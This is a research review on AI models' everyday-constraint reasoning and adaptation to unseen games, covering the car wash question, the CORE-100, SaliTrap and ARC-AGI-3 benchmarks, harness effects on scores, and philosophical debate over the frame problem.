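| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

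Claude Opus 4.6 has the best ordinary accuracy of the ten models but only the fourth-best balanced accuracy. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the constraint-driven action in both versions. There was no scenario in which it usually missed a real constraint.

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The comparison favours the raters, because Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five people who judged each version agreed on the answer. For DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference is within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout were clearly worse. The raters did far better than the people in Rapidata's poll, but the raters had training and written instructions, and the poll contained only one question, chosen because it is a trick question.

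The models were still weakest when an object had to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time on average in these cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. On a question about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time.

Selectivity measures whether a model's answer depends on the constraint, which is not quite the same as how useful the answer is. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking to a car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. Someone who cares mainly about completing the errand could reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a real constraint, to a more selective model that sometimes did.

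Grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade some of the answers, and when its instructions described the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. It made no mistakes on the 480 answers it graded when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response.

### How distance and purpose combine

Li and colleagues also examined how strongly the distance affects the decision. They used seven open models, whose exact probabilities for each next word are available, and calculated a score:

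> s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

The score is positive if the model favours walking and negative if it favours driving. It was measured at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The right choice for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always to drive.

If the need to bring the car governed the decision, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance, and the curve would be flat. The curve actually had nearly the same shape as the one for coffee, falling as the distance grew. The constraint only moved it down by a roughly constant amount δ:

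> s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ between −2.0 and −10.1

The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in all seven models. In six of them, the shift was too small to overcome the preference for walking short distances, and the models did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive to the car wash even at short distances. It reached this correct answer by the same kind of weighing as the other models, but it started with little preference for walking. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9. Adding its average shift of −2.5 gives about −1.6 for a car wash at that distance, or odds of roughly five to one in favour of driving. This result fits its performance on CORE-100, where it often made both kinds of error.

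So the constraint influences these models' decisions but doesn't determine them. That isn't always a problem in practice, because a large enough influence gives the right answer in any ordinary case. In similar tests that varied a price, or the distance to carry something heavy, most of the models were right at every value. But a stronger cue can outweigh the constraint and lead to a wrong answer.

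The researchers made each model choose "walk" or "drive" immediately, without reasoning first, so the curves show only its immediate inclination. A model that writes out its reasoning might notice the constraint.

### Requests that cannot work

In the car wash question, one of the two options on offer is right. People also ask for help with plans that can't work at all, and then the model has to raise the problem itself. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 such requests in a test called SaliTrap. They fall into four groups:

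- *A missing prerequisite*, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon.
- *The wrong environment*, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water.
- *An impossible order of events or bodily ability*, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- *A broken rule*, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes.

Each request is full of numbers and practical details that suggest a calculation is needed. A model succeeds only if it identifies the impossibility and does not supply a plan.

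Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests for difficulty. They tried each candidate request on a strong reasoning model and kept it only if the model failed. If the model noticed the trap, they had the request rewritten to hide it better. They say they wanted to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. This selection can also distort the ranking, since models similar to the screening model will tend to share its mistakes.

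The SaliTrap ranking differs sharply from the CORE-100 ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, where it avoided 14.4% of the traps. GPT-5.4 was ninth of ten on CORE-100 but fourth on SaliTrap. Besides the selection effect, the tasks themselves differ, since CORE-100 shows the model the right action, while SaliTrap requires it to reject a request that offers no alternative. A good score on one is therefore poor evidence of a good score on the other.

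Models sometimes mentioned the problem and then helped with the impossible plan anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes cases where it recognised the trap and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

To test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the researchers returned to the cases in which four of them had noticed a trap but complied. They tried adding a hint to check whether the plan was feasible, describing the trap explicitly, and removing the original task and asking only about the relevant fact. When asked only about the fact, each of the four models answered satisfactorily in over 90% of these cases. Describing the trap also worked, but it gave the answer away.

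Wu and colleagues conclude that the misleading details suppress knowledge the models already have. The experiment supports this only for the cases they retested, in which the models had already shown some of that knowledge by noticing the trap. It doesn't show what knowledge the models had when they missed the trap entirely.

Newer versions avoided somewhat more of the traps. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 4. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 date from April 2026, and the results on CORE-100 come from versions available in July. Neither test includes a model released since September, so the scores may understate what the best models can now do.

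### Can a better prompt help?

If a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, different instructions might be enough to make it do so. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the car wash question with a distance of 100 metres. In one prompt, Jo told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, a method called STAR that people use to prepare for job interviews. In another, Jo gave it facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home.

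| Instructions added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user | 6 |
| The role and STAR | 17 |
| The role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

Making the model state the task helped more than telling it where the car was. In all 17 successful answers with STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which naturally leads to driving. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person.

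Jo also asked the model, after each wrong answer, how the car would get washed if its owner walked. With no added instructions, it then corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is a strong hint, but the result shows that the model could use the relevant fact once something drew attention to it.

The improvement did not hold in a longer prompt. Jo's *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR in a prompt of about ten lines, the model was right in all 100 attempts of a larger check. Jo then put STAR into the full instructions of an interview-coaching product, which were more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

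Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test those instructions separately. Both studies also use only one question, with no version in which walking is the right answer. STAR might make the model more likely to consider the purpose of the trip, or only more likely to choose "drive".

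Li and colleagues checked for this possibility by testing prompts on both halves of their pairs. They tried three general instructions on each of four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably increased selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04, and that model was already among the most selective.

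On HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to list conditions raised the share of prompts it answered correctly ten times out of ten from 66% to 75%. But on CORE-100, the same instruction left its accuracy almost unchanged when the constraint applied and made it choose the constraint-driven action more often when the constraint didn't apply, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. Another instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. The model's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a test without paired questions would not have shown the drop.

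Wu and colleagues found larger benefits on SaliTrap. Both models they tested avoided considerably more traps when given a short instruction to check first whether a task is physically possible. This instruction worked better than requiring a formal verdict on feasibility before the answer, perhaps because a model can write such a verdict and then answer without using it. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so these results can't show whether the instruction also makes a model object to plans that would work.

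## Can today's models work out an environment they have never seen?

To answer the car wash question, a model has to use everyday knowledge it already has. Such knowledge is of little use in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games released in March 2026. The player starts each game without knowing the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing, which makes ARC-AGI-3 the most direct current test of adapting to unforeseen situations.

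### Intelligence as efficient learning

The test grew out of a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a score means little unless we know how much practice and prior knowledge produced it. Most of the Atari agents, for example, had over 900 hours of practice at a single game. A person who matched their scores in an afternoon would have learned far more efficiently, unless they had already spent years playing similar games.

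Chollet also created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs these tests.

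A grid puzzle presents all its evidence at the start. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player also has to decide what evidence to collect.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and has to work out what each one does. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't matter. The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

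In a public game called LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. New players start without knowing any of these rules. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

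The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person may not solve them all.

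There are 135 games in three sets:

- *Public*: 25 games that anyone can play or study.
- *Semi-private*: 55 hidden games for testing commercial models. The foundation has to send these games to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak.
- *Fully private*: 55 hidden games for a competition whose entries run offline.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. They are therefore out-of-distribution for a system prepared using only the public games.

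### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. Suppose people complete a level in h actions and the agent completes it in a actions. Its score for that level is

> S = (h / a)²

A level that the agent fails scores zero. Later levels count for more, so with n levels the score for the whole game is

> (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

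Take a game with three levels, weighted 1, 2 and 3. The agent finishes the first level in 20 actions, the same as the human figure. It takes 60 actions on the second, where the human figure is 30, and it fails the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0, so its score for the game is

> (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25%

An agent can score slightly above 1 on a level by beating the human figure, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, which is 3/6, or 50%, in the example. The overall result is the average of the game scores.

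Squaring the efficiency ratio sharply lowers the scores of agents that take more actions than people. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people on each one scores 25%, and one that takes 26% more scores 63%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent fails most levels or that it solves them inefficiently.

The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level (the slower of the middle two if an even number completed it). It excludes people who gave up, so 100% is a higher standard than the average tester's performance.

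### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. An agent would get about that score by completing only the first level in one game out of ten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the next two records, 7.8% and 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other, a "provider adapter", also preserves its earlier reasoning.

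| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | By August | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* and are for the model's high effort setting. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports 81.2% for the same model on the standard harness, possibly at a different setting.

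Faisal also reports the competition results that the foundation released on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which used only three hidden games, scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions changed the picture, then searched for a solution largely at random.

Competition entries must run offline on a single graphics processor and have nine hours for all the games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed version of an open Qwen model. The agent tests its guesses about a game with short sequences of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files to consult later.

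### Why the harness matters so much

A model's weights don't change while it plays, so, like DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, it can learn about a new game only through what it remembers. The harness determines what it remembers.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

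The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures would fit. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game VC33, so a model could reach the end of that level with no record of how it began.

OpenAI's researchers switched on two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. The researchers estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

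Neither setting contains any information about the games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. ARC Prize now reports results with and without the provider adapter.

The adapter also reduces how much a model gains from thinking longer. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. Perhaps much of the extra thinking on the standard harness went into recovering what the model had already worked out. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

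The 99.9% is a better measure of what GPT-6 Astra can learn than the standard score. The harness stores the model's own reasoning but does not solve any part of the game, and human players can also remember their thoughts between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* nevertheless treats the gap between the scores as a reason to distrust the higher one. The standard score shows how well the model performs when it has to rely on its own notes, which matters to anyone who runs it that way.

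Memory was probably not the only obstacle for the early models. *DiG-bench* (2026), a separate test of discovering hidden rules, includes an experiment that imitated five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in March, cleared every level of all five. Some of its difficulty may have been in reading the grids. But the text games could not reproduce all the spatial logic of the originals, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

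### How an agent can build a theory of a game

Other researchers have built harnesses that do much more than store reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had models write their theory of each game as a computer program. Their agent works in a loop:

1. The model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action.
2. The harness replays all the moves so far and lists those that the program gets wrong, so the model can correct it.
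3. The model uses the program to search for a plan, which costs no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

The last step limits the damage from a wrong theory. Claude Opus 4.8, working without this step, assumed that the refuelling stations in LS20 were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

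On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system, 52.4% without step 4, and 58.8% when it wrote its theory in prose instead of as a program. On all 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness that already let it keep notes and run programs.

NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5 and an agent system called AVO. The company had first used AVO to speed up software for its graphics processors. AVO has a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA connected the same agent to new tools for playing the games.

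NVIDIA presents this as a rise from 30% to 100%, but it is probably comparing a score on hidden games with a score on public ones. The 30% matches Claude Opus 5's score on the foundation's official leaderboard, which uses only hidden games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which suggests that the public games are easier.

A more basic problem with public scores is that anyone building a harness can study the games first. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. A harness developed at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.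 Zeng and colleagues and NVIDIA may have built more general systems, but their public scores can't establish that.

### General ability or practice for the test?

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores since March could mean that models have become much better at adapting to new environments. It could also mean that developers trained them on many similar games, which would make ARC-AGI-3 itself a narrow task.

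The scoring formula doesn't distinguish between these because it counts only the actions an agent takes in the new game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice. The foundation tries to make such practice less useful by designing unusual games and hiding most of them, but it can't inspect what a company used for training. A model that had practised on a million similar games would resemble Sutskever's student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours.

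A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles might cover most of the rules in the hidden set. The foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta. ARC-AGI puzzles use those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI.

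Skill at those puzzles also carries over poorly to the games. In ARC Prize's results table, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The games also require memory and exploration, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone trained these models on lookalike puzzles. But it does show that a high score on one test of new problems can be a poor guide to performance on another.

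Some models may have encountered the public games in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games, so their training data may have included material about the games. *Tycho* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results with newer models.

Unless the games have leaked, a high score on hidden games rules out simple memorisation, but the system may still have practised on similar games. Frieder's team designed its system for the ARC-AGI-3 format, and one of its two selected competition entries used weights from further reinforcement learning. The agent still had to adapt by working out each game's rules during play. But such a system may be much worse at unfamiliar problems that don't look like ARC-AGI-3.

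Better evidence comes from tests that developers had little time to prepare for. DiG-bench appeared in August, only weeks before GPT-6 Astra. Its games use short strings of text instead of coloured grids, and the player has to discover the rules and how to win. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness, and all 21 with Schema. It isn't obvious that training on copies of ARC-AGI-3 would produce that result, though wider practice at puzzles with hidden rules might.

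*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, each designed to differ from the public ones. The model solved all 112 levels it played. However, agents running on the same model wrote the games, and several are versions of well-known puzzles, which weakens the evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar environment. No person has played the games, so there is no human baseline.

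OpenAI also points to a case outside puzzle tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game has written rules and a well-known predecessor, so the model had much more information to work from than in ARC-AGI-3.

Together, these results make it unlikely that practice on ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes explains the whole rise. The best models can work out the rules of many small, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. It is unknown how much of this ability came from training on other puzzle games. The memory settings don't help settle this, because they let a model use an ability it already has, wherever it came from.

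Even a fully general explanation would cover only a limited kind of environment. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and are less complex than the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can answer a question about the rules. The game also doesn't change while the agent thinks. A driverless car approaching an unfamiliar road closure has neither advantage.

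Developers could help settle the dispute by disclosing whether they trained on such games. Otherwise, the most informative result is a model's first attempt at a new kind of test, before anyone has built practice material for it. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If the models that now score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 start close to zero again on the new test, their earlier success will look more like skill at a particular kind of game.

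## Is the frame problem a fair test of a system that learns?

The frame problem arose in machines that stored knowledge as sentences and deduced what to do from them. Game-playing agents, robots and language models learn from examples or rewards instead, and nobody writes frame axioms for them. We need to know whether they have the frame problem before we judge them by it.

The logical version of the frame problem hardly applies to systems that learn, though the relevance problem is harder to dismiss. A neural network predicts the colour of a moved object from what it has learned, not from axioms. If it has learned that objects keep their colour when moved, it will predict this. Any other prediction is an ordinary error, which calls for better training rather than better notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logical frame problem plays no part in the daily work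 of researchers who build robots without symbolic representations.

### Does the problem belong only to machines that store sentences?

Dennett's robots and the tea-making robot all consult a store of sentence-like facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frame problem gets much of its philosophical importance from the assumption that thinking is computation over such representations. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to worry about the problem.

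*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) describes the view of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, that the frame problem is a pseudoproblem which exists only because researchers started from a wrong model of human intelligence. They assumed that the world consists of separate facts and that the mind works by manipulating symbols for them. Dreyfus argued that most everyday activity depends on skill, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing facts. For example, a cyclist in traffic doesn't look up facts about balance and then decide which of them matter.

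Neural networks seem to fit this way out. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes their training as a gradual correction of errors that needs no explicit list of hypotheses and does not look like symbolic inference. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that language models have sidestepped the frame problem. An answer of 500 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take

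> 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

different forms, and no computer could compare them all. A language model never tries. It picks a plausible next word, then another, and its attention mechanism gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the choice. It learned what to attend to from billions of human documents, so on this view it has absorbed people's sense of what is relevant along with their knowledge.

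Heylighen defines the frame problem as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. Language models avoid that difficulty, but only two of Dennett's three robots failed because they examined too much. The first, R1, acted promptly on a plausible plan and overlooked the bomb on the wagon. A model that recommends walking to the car wash makes the same kind of mistake. Learning has removed the need for an exhaustive search, but it doesn't ensure that a model uses the facts that matter.

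### Why a different format may not be enough

Other philosophers hold that an agent has to determine what is relevant however it stores its knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem arises even for neural networks. Any agent has more information than it can use in the time available, so something has to determine which part of it affects the next action. Storing that information in millions of connection strengths instead of a list of sentences changes how the selection works but doesn't remove the need for it.

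Dreyfus made an argument of this kind against designers who hoped to write rules for relevance. A machine must recognise the context to know what is relevant, but it can recognise the context only by picking out relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts". Gryz gives the example of two dots in a picture, which we can recognise as eyes only if we already see a face. Dennett's bomb is another example. R1 had every reason to ignore the temperature outside the room, but a temperature of −100 °C would matter, because the cold would freeze the bomb and make R1's plan safe. A rule for checking the temperature would need a second rule for when to apply it, and so on.

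A trained network avoids this form of the regress because it doesn't have to settle one context before starting on the next. It can interpret the dots and the face together, since each makes the other more likely. Heylighen describes attention similarly, as strengthening interpretations that support each other and suppressing the rest. This works if training has linked the right things. A network that never encountered a case in which temperature affected a bomb, or anything similar, may have no such link to strengthen.

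Dreyfus did not think that giving up stored sentences was enough either. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that reacted directly to what their sensors detected, without consulting a detailed internal description of the world. Dreyfus said that these robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant. For example, if a designer has decided that a robot should turn away from every obstacle, the robot never has to work out what matters, and it will turn away even from a door that it could push open.

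This criticism fits a narrowly trained agent well. The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle also responded to a fixed feature, although training, not an engineer, had selected it. When the paddle stopped being informative, most of them could not switch to the ball.

Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which past experience leaves the brain with stable activity patterns that sort situations by the response they call for. This may explain how people react to familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, Dreyfus appealed to our general familiarity with how things behave, which lets us step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he never explained how we work this out. It also describes a proposal by Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, in which many specialised processes assess relevance in parallel and a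 shared workspace combines their contributions. No central process has to look through everything, but each specialised process must still have learned what to respond to.

### Where the frame goes when a system learns

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that when researchers stopped writing rules by hand, the frame moved into the choice of training data, the network's architecture and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. (Fauriat discloses that Claude generated the paper's prose.) Colleagues can see and question a statistician's choice to leave a variable out of an analysis, but the equivalent choices in a trained network are much harder to find and dispute.

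Several of the experiments on narrow training illustrate this. The CoinRun designers chose training data in which "go right" worked as well as "go to the coin". The Othello network was trained only to predict moves, so it kept the information that affects legal moves and reconstructed the rest of the board badly. In the simulated solar systems, a network given two past positions learned about force, whereas one given a hundred learned about ellipses. In each case, a person's decision about training or design affected what the system treated as relevant, without anyone writing a rule about relevance.

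The failures that follow can come without warning. Fauriat points out that an influence missing from a model doesn't widen its error bars, because it doesn't enter the calculation at all. The standard illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. Suppose it starts with no opinion about how likely this is and applies a simple textbook rule. After n feedings in a row, it estimates the chance of another at

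> (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 300 mornings the turkey's estimate is 99.7%, and it is highest on the day the farmer kills the turkey for a holiday meal. KataGo similarly put its chance of winning above 99% shortly before it lost a ring of stones.

Training limits what a system can treat as relevant, but the system may still handle situations that were not among its training cases. A CoinRun agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of its levels later collected them elsewhere, and the best language models now work out puzzle games whose rules they have never seen. Fauriat therefore goes too far in claiming that a system has no representation of anything it was not trained to consider.

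Fauriat argues that any procedure for checking whether a frame is adequate must also leave things out, and so has a frame of its own. This applies to every finite reasoner, including people, so it can't explain why a person still returns the ball in Pong after the opponent freezes, while PPO doesn't. The difference must come from how much each has learned and how readily each can revise it. Fauriat allows that new considerations can enter from outside, for instance through exploration, which ARC-AGI-3 requires of its players.

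### Has active inference solved the problem?

Some researchers offer active inference, a theory of the mind, as a general solution. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors, and adds that an agent can also reduce an error by acting. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can revise the expectation or turn on the heating.

The theory's main tool for dealing with relevance is called precision-weighting. The precision of a signal is a measure of its reliability (one divided by its variance), and the agent pays more attention to errors in signals that it expects to be precise. Suppose a robot estimates how far away a cup is from its camera, which gives a distance x₁ with precision π₁, and from its touch sensor, which gives x₂ with precision π₂. The best combined estimate is

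> (π₁x₁ + π₂x₂) / (π₁ + π₂)

If the camera indicates 10 cm with precision 4 and the touch sensor 12 cm with precision 1, the estimate is 10.4 cm. In the dark, the camera's precision might fall to 0.25, and the same readings would give an estimate of 11.6 cm. The robot now relies mostly on touch, so one could say the camera has become less relevant.

*Framing the predictive mind* considers the reply that relevance is just precision-weighting, but doubts that supporters can fit everything relevance involves into the theory as easily as they claim. The cup example suggests one reason for doubt. The formula gives the right answer only if the robot lowers π₁ when the lights go out, so the robot must already have learned that darkness affects cameras. If the trouble came from something it had never encountered, such as a mirror behind the cup, the formula alone would not make it rely less on the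 camera.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, argue that the mathematics must be supplemented by enactive cognitive science, which explains meaning by how living things maintain themselves. Food matters to an animal because the animal would die without it. On this view, an artificial agent with nothing at stake would lack the basis organisms have for distinguishing what matters from what doesn't. Heylighen agrees about organisms but thinks a language model can acquire these distinctions second-hand, from what people write.

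A later paper, *What active inference still can't do* (2025), concludes that no account based on active inference, including the newest, explains how agents find what is relevant, and that every other framework in cognitive science has also failed to explain it. If so, people mostly manage to find what is relevant even though nobody can explain how. The lack of an explanation is therefore not evidence that a machine lacks the ability.

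The way a system was trained doesn't settle the matter either. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict text can only predict text. A training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. We also can't infer that a model must share our sense of relevance because it learned from our texts, so we have to test whether it does.

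### Green, grue and the case for the test

The best reason to use the frame problem as a test is that narrow training fixes in advance what can matter. Write x for everything that varies in training and z for everything that stays at one value, z₀. Training scores a rule f only on its outputs f(x, z₀), so two rules that agree whenever z = z₀ get the same score, however much they differ at other values of z. In the Atari game Boxing, for example, the colour of the player's own fighter is part of z. The rules "my fighter is the one I can move" and "my fighter is the one with the usual colour" fit the training data equally well, and the play of agents trained with PPO collapsed when the colour changed.

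Nelson Goodman's example of this difficulty uses an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green before some future time t and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t has not arrived, also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colours after t. We dismiss "grue" as artificial. A network that starts from random numbers has no vocabulary that favours "green" over "grue", although its design may still make some rules easier to learn than others.

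Fodor invented the property of being a "fridgeon", which every particle gains whenever his refrigerator is switched on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman showed that induction works only with the right set of properties, and Fodor showed the same for the law of inertia, the assumption that most things stay as they are. Gryz observes that natural properties raise the same problem. An elementary particle's location changes even more often than its status as a fridgeon, but we ignore it because it hardly ever matters to what we do. Gryz concludes that finding the right properties means finding the relevant ones, so Fodor's problem reduces to Dennett's.

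There is some evidence that networks use properties that people would find as odd as grue. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, describes an image classifier that correctly labelled pictures of a volcano, some foxes, some bananas, an ambulance and an abaya. After researchers altered the pictures in ways a person can barely see, it labelled all five as a mushroom. Seager suggests that the network's categories only partly overlap with ours, so they agree on most pictures but differ on others for no reason we can recognise.

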